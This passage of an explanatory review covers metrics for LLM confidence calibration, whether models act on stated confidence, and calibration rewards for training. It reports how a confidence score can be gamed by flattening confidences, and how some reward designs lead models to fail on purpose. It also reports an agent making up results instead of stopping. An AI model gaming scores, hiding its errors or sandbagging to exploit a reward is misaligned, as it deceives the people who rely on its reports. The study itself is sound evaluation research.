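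The flat model is perfectly calibrated, so its E is 0 and its S is 0.70. The sorting model is right on 95 percent of the upper group, which matches its confidence, but on only 32.5 percent of the lower group, where its confidence is 35 percent. Its E is therefore 0.01 and its S is 0.693. The flat model ranks first, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which items it got wrong.

The difference matters when someone uses the confidence scores. If a company has time to check 40 of the 100 results, it can check the sorting model's 40 low-confidence results and catch 27 of the 30 errors. With the flat model, it has to pick 40 at random and catches only 12 errors on average.

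A score is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when the model reports its true probability. S isn't one, because the effect of each report on E depends on the other items in the same group. In the sorting model's lower group, the confidences add up to 14 but only 13 items are right. Suppose the test has one more item, which the model has a 95 percent chance of getting right. S averages about 0.695 if the model reports 0.95, but about 0.700 if it reports 0.35, because the item then falls in the lower group, where a right action helps make up the shortfall.

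A model doesn't normally have access to its own results during a test, but its developer can still exploit the same weakness. If an earlier test showed a success rate of 70 percent, the developer could replace every confidence value with 0.70. This would raise the sorting model's S to 0.70 and remove all the information that helps users find its errors.

### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

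Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

As before, c_i is the confidence on item i and y_i is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If the model's true probability of being right on an item is p and it reports c, the item's average contribution to the sum is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the reported confidence c, and the second is zero only when c equals p, so the model always does best by reporting p. The flat model's Brier score is 0.21 and the sorting model's is 0.1165. Lower is better, so the Brier score ranks the sorting model above the flat model, the reverse of their order under S.

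If every confidence value has its own bin, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(acc_b − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration and equals the square of the RMS calibration error. The second measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. It grows as the groups' accuracies move away from overall accuracy, and it lowers the Brier score. The third part depends only on overall accuracy.

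| Model | Calibration part | Discrimination part | A(1 − A) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 0.00025 | 0.09375 | 0.21 | 0.1165 |

S includes accuracy and a measure of calibration but no measure of discrimination, so the sorting model gets no credit for its main advantage.

The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The sorting model has 70 right and 30 wrong actions, which form 2,100 right-wrong pairs. The right action has higher confidence in 1,539 pairs and ties in 522, so AUROC is (1,539 + 261)/2,100, or 0.857. The flat model gets 0.50 because every pair is a tie.

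AUROC can't replace E, because rescaling the confidences without changing their order doesn't affect AUROC. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves this. If the sorting model reported 0.10 and 0.05 instead of 0.95 and 0.35, its AUROC would still be 0.857, but its E would rise to 0.62.

### Better calibration without better information

Because S has no term for discrimination, a developer can raise S substantially without making the confidence more informative. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) gives an example from a public set of 47,837 IT support requests in eight categories. Four language models classified 1,000 of these tickets and stated a confidence for each, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. For each of the eight setups, Gupta used 500 other tickets to fit an isotonic regression,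 which adjusts stated confidences to match observed success rates and never reverses the order of two confidences.

The correction lowered the eight ECE values by 86 to 98 percent, from a range of 0.332 to 0.594 down to a range of 0.014 to 0.049. AUROC changed by at most 0.007.

In one tested setup, GPT-4o-mini with worked examples reported a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket, although it was right on only 45.9 percent of them. The correction changed each 1.000 to 0.480. With classification accuracy as A, this raises S from 0.21 to 0.45, but AUROC stays at 0.500 because the confidence is still the same for every ticket and doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

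Better discrimination requires information that the stated confidence lacks. When Gupta replaced the stated confidence with the share of the eight setups that chose the same category, AUROC ranged from 0.590 to 0.773.

AUROC also depends on how the evaluator treats unreadable replies. About 15 percent of Llama-3-8B's replies were unreadable when it was given worked examples, and Gupta counts such replies as wrong answers with a confidence of 0. This makes the model's confidence look more informative than it is, since the evaluator supplied those zeros.

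### Evidence from agents and forecasts

Newer models are better calibrated, but their discrimination hasn't consistently improved. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing.

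Calibration, measured as 1 − ECE (the same factor that S uses), improved noticeably in recent models. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and fell for some of the newest models. The improvement on τ-bench is less certain because it rests on only 26 different tasks. The evaluation excludes the other 24 tasks in the original set because earlier work had found errors in them. An agent that confidently solves a task with a faulty answer key is marked wrong and so appears overconfident, and calibration was better on the verified tasks than on the full set.

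Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the figures for each agent, and two of the agents resemble the flat and sorting models:

| Agent | Accuracy | 1 − ECE | AUROC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third in overall reliability | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.640 |
| Sixth in overall reliability | 0.711 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.633 |

The product ranks the first agent slightly higher, although its confidence separates successes from failures little better than a coin toss.

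A model that always reports its own success rate, A, as its confidence has a Brier score of A(1 − A). Only three of the 15 agents in the tracker had a better Brier score than such a model would at the same accuracy, and none of the three most accurate agents did. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of how predictable an agent is, because it covers both calibration and discrimination.

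The paper's printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, so the flat model would get 0 instead of 0.50 and the sorting model 0.73 instead of 0.857. Ties are common in stated confidences, so anyone who reuses the formula for them would need to add half credit for each tied pair.

The Brier skill score compares a model with a forecaster who always states the base rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the forecaster's, so a positive value means the model did better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) used it to test five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Accuracy ranged from 64.3 to 69.3 percent and ECE from 0.120 to 0.395. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score, at 0.057.

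The right answer was "yes" for 40 percent of the questions. A forecaster who knew only this could answer "no" every time and state a 40 percent probability of "yes". This forecaster would be right on 60 percent of the questions with an E of 0, for an S of 0.60. By the published figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has an S of 0.61, and the other four models have between 0.40 and 0.47.

The low scores of those four models may have more to do with the prompt than with their forecasting. Nel asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", not the probability that the model's own answer was right. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 percent on only one of the 300 questions. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40 percent of the questions, but it was right on 65.3 percent.

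GPT-5.2 probably reported its confidence in its own answer. If so, its average confidence was about 15 points above its accuracy, and its ECE would be at least 0.15 but could be far lower than the published 0.395. The other three models' results contain a similar mismatch between answers and probabilities. The finding that four of five models did worse than the base rate is therefore weak evidence about their calibration.

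### Different error rates at the same confidence

Even a model that sorts well can give the same confidence to very different items. Suppose the sorting model is right 65 percent of the time on 20 of the 40 items it gives a confidence of 0.35, and always wrong on the other 20. The group's accuracy is still 32.5 percent, so E doesn't change, but 0.35 is a poor estimate for every item in the group.

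The cost of treating such items alike is called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that it can affect even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use it to split the expected Brier score into three losses:

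- Calibration loss is the average squared gap between a confidence and the accuracy at that confidence.
- Grouping loss is the average squared gap between the accuracy at a confidence and each item's own probability of being right.
- Irreducible loss remains even if the model reports the true probability for every item.

The flat model is an extreme case of grouping loss. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of getting each of 60 items right and a 32.5 percent chance on each of the other 40. The model's Brier score of 0.21 then consists of 0.094 in grouping loss and 0.116 in irreducible loss, with no calibration loss.

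Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by asking Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measuring its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. The calibration curve for all the questions was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Calibration also tended to be better for well-known people.

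An average grouping loss can hide such failures too. For these birth dates, the estimated grouping loss was only 0.0021, compared with a total Brier score of 0.114. (Other Brier scores in the same results exceed 1, so the researchers seem to have used a version that runs from 0 to 2.) The estimate is a lower bound, and averaging over all items gives little weight to small groups. Evaluators who care about particular groups of users should therefore compute E separately for each group.

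The groups that matter may not be known in advance. Chen and colleagues also used a decision tree to find groups automatically from the model's internal representation of each question. Recalibrating each group separately improved the Brier score and the grouping loss. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) developed new estimators that can also identify groups with systematic over- or underconfidence. They found substantial grouping loss in language models' answers, though less in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions.

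### Equal gaps with unequal risks

ECE gives a gap between confidence and accuracy the same weight at every level of confidence. Suppose one model always reports 0.99 and is right 94 percent of the time, while another always reports 0.55 and is right 50 percent of the time. Both have an ECE of 0.05. But the first model makes six times as many errors as its confidence implies (6 percent instead of 1 percent), while the second makes only 1.1 times as many (50 percent instead of 45 percent). This matters to users who skip checks when a model reports 0.99, because they are relying on an error rate of 1 percent.

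Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that a gap at confidence c should be judged relative to the stated error rate, 1 − c. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1/(1 − c_i), summed over the wrong items only

The ratio is 1 on average for a calibrated model, and a higher value indicates overconfidence. The two models above would get 6 and 1.1. A ratio of 6 means that a calibrated model with the same confidences would need a test six times as large to make as many errors, on average.

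They also prove that a test can have an ECE below 1/N and an arbitrarily large CSR. For example, suppose a model reports 0.9999 confidence on each of 100 items and gets one wrong. Its E is 0.0099 and its S is 0.98, but its CSR is 100, because a calibrated model would average one error in 10,000 items.

CSR is undefined if any confidence is exactly 1, so it can't be calculated for GPT-4o-mini's answers on the support tickets. One confident error can also dominate the result. A calibrated model would make at least one error in about 1 percent of tests like the example with 100 items. Yet the paper's formula for the standard deviation puts the CSR in that example about ten standard deviations above 1, which would make chance a practically impossible explanation. In the paper's simulations, its normal approximation also underestimated how often extreme values occur on small tests.

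The flat model gets a perfect CSR of 1, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair the ratio with a separate measure of how informative the confidence is. They also argue that ECE mostly reflects low-confidence items because the low-confidence bins hold the most items. This doesn't fit the language models above, most of which report high confidence most of the time. Their objection to equal weights still applies to such models.

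### Accuracy counted twice

Because an extra right action from an overconfident model both raises A and lowers E, S counts the same improvement twice. Suppose a model always reports 0.95 and is right less often than that. Its E is 0.95 − A, which gives

S = A × (1 − 0.95 + A) = A(A + 0.05)

The score S is 0.39 when accuracy A is 0.60, and 0.68 when A is 0.80. Accuracy is a third higher in the second case, but the score is 74 percent higher.

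In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects comparisons between models. They paired small models with large ones from the same family, and compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. All were open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Five question sets and three sources of confidence gave 120 comparisons. Pairs with larger differences in accuracy tended to have larger differences in ECE, with a correlation of −0.670 over 40 averages.

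The researchers then compared calibration in three ways that control for accuracy:

- **Shared outcomes:** they used only the items that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Reweighting:** they gave the stronger model's errors more weight and its right answers less, until its accuracy matched the weaker model's.
- **Shared answers:** they had both models rate the same pool of answers instead of only their own.

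Consider two models that always report a confidence of 0.95, one with an accuracy of 0.80 and the other 0.60. Reweighting the stronger model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy multiplies the weight of its errors by 2 and of its right answers by 0.75. This raises its expected calibration error, E, from 0.15 to 0.35, the same as the weaker model's.

These controls often changed which model looked better calibrated. The ranking reversed in up to 53 percent of comparisons between small and large models and up to 65 percent of comparisons with and without step-by-step reasoning, depending on the metric, the source of confidence and the type of control. The model with the lower ECE stayed ahead under all three controls in only 28.3 percent of the 120 comparisons. MMLU-Pro had the most stable rankings, with no reversal in half of its comparisons.

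But reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, so a reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose a stronger model always reports 0.80 and is right 80 percent of the time, while a weaker one always reports 0.65 and is right 60 percent of the time. Their E values are 0 and 0.05. Reweighting the stronger model's results to give 60 percent accuracy raises its E to 0.20, so the weaker model appears better calibrated.

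The reversal rates therefore measure how strongly calibration rankings depend on accuracy, but not how often those rankings are wrong. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that if confidence is fixed at any value above 0.5, the Brier score improves as accuracy rises. They still consider both measures meaningful for a single model on a fixed set of answers, where accuracy does not differ and so cannot distort the comparison.

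### Where calibration error remains useful

ECE is easier to interpret than the Brier score because it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. A Brier score of 0.1165 can't be read this way because it also depends on how uncertain the items are. The sorting model would score 0.116 even if it reported the exact probability for each group.

Reporting calibration error separately also helps a developer choose a fix. A simple correction can fix confidences that are consistently too high, as it did for the support tickets, but if a model gives every action about the same confidence, the correction can't make those confidences show which actions are more likely to be right.

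Calibration matters most when a system compares confidence with a fixed threshold. In Gupta's illustrative costs, automatically routing a ticket costs nothing if it goes to the right team and 5 if it goes to the wrong one, while having a person sort it costs 1. So automatic routing is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least 0.80. With that threshold and GPT-4o-mini's original confidence of 1.000, the system would route every ticket automatically, at an average cost of about 2.7. With the corrected confidence of 0.480, it would send every ticket to a person, at a cost of 1. AUROC is 0.500 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

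The correction prevented expensive mistakes, but it didn't make the models useful for routing. Seven of the eight setups sent every ticket to a person, and the best one, Claude Haiku 4.5 with worked examples, routed only 19 of 1,000 automatically. With the same costs and threshold, the flat model would send all 100 of its items to a person, at a total cost of 100. The sorting model has a slightly lower S, but its total cost would be only 55, because it would handle its 60 high-confidence items automatically, with three errors, and send the other 40 to a person.

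## Whether models act on the confidence they state

In the ticket example, a separate program compared each confidence with a threshold and decided what to do. A language model that decides for itself whether to answer may ignore its own confidence and answer even when that confidence is low. This would not show up in the score A × (1 − E), because A depends only on the actions and E only on the confidences and outcomes.

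Suppose that all 100 requests in a test are answerable, so every abstention counts as an error under the label convention. Two models would give equally good answers if they had to answer everything. Both report a 0.90 chance of being right on 50 requests, where 45 of their answers would be right, and a 0.30 chance on the other 50, where 15 would be right. The careful model abstains on 20 of the low-confidence requests. The random model abstains on ten requests picked at random from the whole test. On average, they get these results:

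| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | A | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54 | 26 | 20 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Random | 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |

The random model gets the same score but gives users ten more wrong answers. E here is based on the models' confidence in all 100 answers, including the ones they withheld. Basing E on their confidence in the action wouldn't distinguish the models either. Abstaining is never right on this test, so both could report 0 confidence in each abstention and keep an E of 0.

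### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

To test whether a model acts on its confidence, an evaluator needs to know what it should do at each level. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. At confidence c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average, which is at least zero only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.80 for a penalty of 4 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

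*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* uses this rule in a test called RiskEval. The prompt states the points, including a penalty of up to 100, but not the threshold. The researchers gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. Average confidence and ECE hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make a question harder. But the models also kept answering almost every question.

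The table shows four of the models on GPQA, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 0.91. The last column is the share of actions that agree with the threshold.

| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.675 | 0.089 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.859 | 0.089 | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.945 | 0.066 | 42.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.965 | 0.159 | 64.5% |

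GPT-5-nano was fairly well calibrated, but it nearly always stated a confidence below the threshold and answered anyway, which is strong evidence that it ignored its stated confidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest agreement of the ten models, although its ECE was almost twice that of GPT-5-nano. When a model answers everything, its agreement is the share of questions on which its confidence reaches the threshold, so overconfidence raises agreement. Gemini-2.5-Flash's high agreement is therefore weak evidence that it acted on its stated confidence.

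The researchers also enforced the threshold afterwards, replacing each model's choice to answer or abstain with the one its stated confidence implied. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, this improved the average points of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale that divides the points by 1 + λ. The researchers conclude that the confidence is often useful but the models don't use it. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, so much of the gain may come from answering less often rather than from choosing the right questions to answer.

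Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. But both versions of the prompt also told them to provide their best answer, which may have encouraged them to answer regardless of the penalty.

### Bets, searches and challenges

The gap also appears in choices other than whether to answer or abstain. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of seven models with their behaviour in three experiments.

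The models estimated the probability of events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then bet up to $100 at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 60 percent chance when the market gives it 45 percent should bet that it will happen. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Most of the models could do the task in principle, since six of the seven always chose the right side in a simpler version with a fair coin. But the betting prompt showed the models the market's odds and told them to form their own estimate again, so some bets may reflect a revised estimate instead of contradicting the original one.

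Pal and colleagues tested whether models search less often when they are more confident. The models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. The prompt said the tool gave reliably correct answers. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if searching always becomes rarer as confidence rises and −1 if it always becomes more common. Most correlations were moderately positive, but some were close to zero, including the one for Mistral's stated confidence.

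The researchers challenged each model by telling it that its answer was wrong, then recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when its confidence is high. With token probabilities as the measure of confidence, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44, on the same scale from −1 to 1. On GPQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of −0.17, which means it was slightly more likely to change its answer when its confidence was higher.

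Better-calibrated models didn't reliably behave more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency across models averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, depending on the experiment and the source of confidence. With only seven models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

Pal and colleagues also compare sources of confidence. Stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers had similar average ECEs (0.127 and 0.117) but different average consistency (0.36 and 0.61). The consistency comparison is unreliable because the researchers used sampled answers only in the challenges, and only for the three open models. For those same models and challenges, token probabilities had an average consistency of 0.41, so sampling seems to predict behaviour in the challenges better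 than token probabilities do. Token probabilities also had a much higher average ECE, at 0.428.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models do use confidence when they choose an action, although the results above could suggest otherwise. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from the token probabilities, corrected for overconfidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

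GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. Under the threshold formula, a model should switch between abstaining and answering at this confidence if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 3.3 times the reward for a right one. GPT-4o's switch was gradual, and an increase of 0.1 in confidence reduced its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

Using confidence in this way would lower GPT-4o's action accuracy, A. When the model could abstain, the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 36 to 13 percent, but the share it answered correctly also fell, from 64 to 30 percent. Every question had a right answer, so A falls from 0.64 to 0.30 under the label convention. Under the forced-answer convention, A would fall to about 0.53 if the model's answers were otherwise unchanged.

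Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causally affects abstention by changing the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The abstention rate was 7.0 percent with the strongest addition and 66.5 percent with the strongest subtraction.

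The experiment shows that this internal signal affects abstention. However, the signal may partly represent an inclination to abstain, not just confidence in an answer, because the researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstain option.

In a further experiment, the prompt gave the model a confidence threshold and told it to abstain if its confidence was lower. GPT-4o was too cautious, since at a confidence of 0.80 it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 0.46. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100 percent. Models can therefore apply a threshold, but whether they do depends heavily on the prompt. The prompt for free abstention warned that some questions might have no correct option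 and advised the model to play it safe, while RiskEval asked for the best answer and left the model to work out the threshold.

### What the stated number reflects

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models for verbal confidence ratings. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict whether a model would abstain even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

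Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed up on this result by testing eight models on four sets of questions. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that another choice would follow. Kumaran then showed the model its answer again and had it choose whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know."

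Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model always withheld answers below a confidence of 0.60, its confidence would predict that decision perfectly but would still predict correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore took four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model withheld an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

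The model's internal activity showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, activity recorded just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice, predicted its later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. The same activity predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect both how likely an answer is to be right and how readily the model stands by it. The evidence is weaker for models that reason step by step, because token probabilities after a long chain of reasoning capture only part of their uncertainty. Kumaran could compare stated confidence with token probabilities in seven cases for such models, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of them.

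This conclusion is compatible with the RiskEval results because the experiments test different things. Kumaran's AUROC measures whether a model abstains more often when its confidence is lower, while RiskEval tests whether the model abstains below the right confidence level for the stated penalty. A model that abstains on its least confident 5 percent of questions would do perfectly on the first test, but badly on the second if the penalty called for abstaining on 90 percent. A model can therefore have a usable internal confidence signal even if its stated confidence and its choices draw on that signal differently.

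### Changed actions with unchanged probabilities

A model's actions can also change while its stated probability stays almost the same. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions such as whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. On the original questions, which were about share prices, they gave a probability 6.5 percent of the time when they saw only the question. When they also saw a panel of technical market indicators, they did so 54.0 percent of the time, though the probabilities themselves barely changed.

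In a separate comparison, the models gave a probability 24.5 percent of the time without a panel of indicators, 37.6 percent with a real panel and 36.8 percent with a fabricated one. This suggests that the panel's professional appearance, rather than its information, prompted them to answer. Three models responded strongly and two weakly, while each of the other seven either always gave a probability or never did.

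Giving a probability isn't necessarily overconfident, though. If an outcome is close to a coin toss, an answer of 50 percent is honest. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50 percent, the rate with the full panel fell from 54.0 percent to 7.5 percent, so most of the models' answers were close to 50 percent. In giving those answers, the models broke the test's rule that they should decline, but they didn't claim to know what would happen.

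The models also behaved very differently when they first had to judge whether the question was predictable. They called it inherently unpredictable 90 percent of the time, and gave a probability in only 0.4 percent of those cases. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline such questions. It stopped giving probabilities on the original questions, but the training failed when the required format left no room to reason before choosing.

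Agents can recognise a problem and still carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering 11 records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the problem in 84.4 percent of the tasks, but stopped for the correct reason, without making up a result, in only 40.6 percent. The study judged recognition from the record of the agent's work, not from a stated probability, so it is indirect evidence about confidence.

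Changing the instructions and control program around the model raised the second figure from 45.3 percent in a new baseline run to 93.8 percent on the tasks used to choose the changes. But after a similar search for changes on customer-service tasks, the rate stayed at 25.0 percent on new tasks that called for stopping, and the share of feasible tasks the agent completed fell from 59.4 to 28.1 percent.

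### Checking actions against the threshold

An evaluator can report threshold agreement next to S, using RiskEval's measure:

1. Ask the model to answer every item and state its confidence, without offering the option to abstain.
2. Run the test again with that option, and state the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt.
3. Calculate the threshold from those points, and count the share of items on which the model answered at or above it or abstained below it.

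Confidence should be measured in a separate run from the decision, because Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured alongside an instructed threshold already reflected the decision. However, the model may prefer a different answer in the second run. GPT-4o's original choice was still its most likely answer for 82 percent of the questions.

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.50. The careful model in the opening example follows it on 70 of 100 requests, answering 50 with high confidence and declining 20 with low confidence. The random model follows it on 50 on average. The check therefore distinguishes two models that have the same S.

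Agreement should be published alongside E, because a model that always answers with a confidence of 1 has perfect agreement at every threshold, however often it is wrong. Testing several penalties also guards against this problem. A calibrated model with varied confidences should abstain more as the penalty rises, so if its abstention rate stays flat, its decisions are not accounting for the penalty.

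The simple share also treats a near miss like a serious mistake. With a penalty of 4, answering at a confidence of 0.79 loses 0.05 points on average compared with abstaining, while answering at 0.30 loses 2.5. RiskEval therefore also reports the average distance between confidence and threshold, counting the distance as zero when the action is consistent with the stated confidence. If the evaluator can't assign numerical penalties, the rank correlation that Pal and colleagues used can show whether abstention becomes rarer as confidence rises, but not whether the model abstains often enough.

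Improving agreement can lower S. If the careful model followed the threshold exactly, it would abstain on all 50 low-confidence requests. This would reduce its wrong answers from 26 to 5, but it would also reduce its right answers from 54 to 45, and S would drop from 0.54 to 0.45.

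## Scores that replace calibration error

Most scores proposed to replace calibration error award points for each item and average them over the test. The points depend on whether the model was right and on either how confident it was or whether it answered. These scores need no bins, errors on different items can't cancel out, and chance doesn't bias the average.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

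*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes a training reward that can also serve as a test score. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the item's Brier penalty:

R = y − (c − y)²

As in the Brier score, c is the confidence and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c². At a confidence of 0.9, these scores are 0.99 and −0.81.

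To see what this rewards, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. It earns p points for correctness on average, and its average Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so honest confidence scores highest, at p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has a 30 percent chance, honest confidence scores 0.36 with the first and 0.09 with the second.

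A model trained only to minimise the Brier score would learn to fail on purpose. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.24 when the model reports its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty. Under the combined reward, deliberate failure earns 0, and an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more.

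*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Some of the needed passages were missing. The method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), was almost as accurate as ordinary training for correctness, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0 percent, but its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. The average of R over the test, which equals accuracy minus the Brier score, was 0.41 instead of 0.26.

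A separate model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers also reached 0.41 on these questions, but it requires running two large models. On six other question sets, RLCR averaged 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the separate judge and 0.08 for ordinary training. RLCR's ECE on those sets was still 0.21, so the training only partly carried over to new kinds of questions.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. Adding that reasoning to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

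An evaluator can apply the same formula to actions by setting y to 1 whenever the action was right, including a proper refusal. The average then splits into three parts:

average R = A² + discrimination part − calibration part

The last two are the parts of the Brier score defined earlier. A model that abstains on everything and reports the abstention share u as its confidence scores u², compared with u under S. On the 100-request test, its score falls from 0.30 to 0.09, while the example model scores 0.51.

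Declining every request can still score well when most requests should be declined. On the test with 80 requests to decline, it gets 0.64. The model that took the right action on 75 percent of those requests can now overtake it, but only if its Brier score is below 0.11, which requires higher confidence in its right actions than in its wrong ones.

### Rewards that models can exploit

Some calibration penalties give a model a reason to fail on purpose even when a correctness point is added. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* identifies which combinations avoid this. Honest confidence must get the highest average score, and a right answer at a confidence close to 0 must score at least as high as a wrong one.

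Correctness minus the Brier penalty just meets the second condition, since right and wrong answers both score 0 at a confidence of 0. If the evaluator doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer at a confidence of 0 scores −1 and a wrong one still scores 0. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so the model would score higher on those questions by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

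The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same problem. It adds ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) to the reward for a wrong one. Since ln c has no lower limit as c approaches 0, one correctness point can't always offset the penalty for low confidence in a right answer. A model earns more by failing deliberately than by making an honest attempt when p is below about 0.65.

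The paper reports training Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards to see whether models would exploit these weaknesses. The table gives the resulting accuracy on parts of three question sets. Each question in the modified HotpotQA is missing two passages, and is harder if it needs one of them. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
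|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Brier penalty only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
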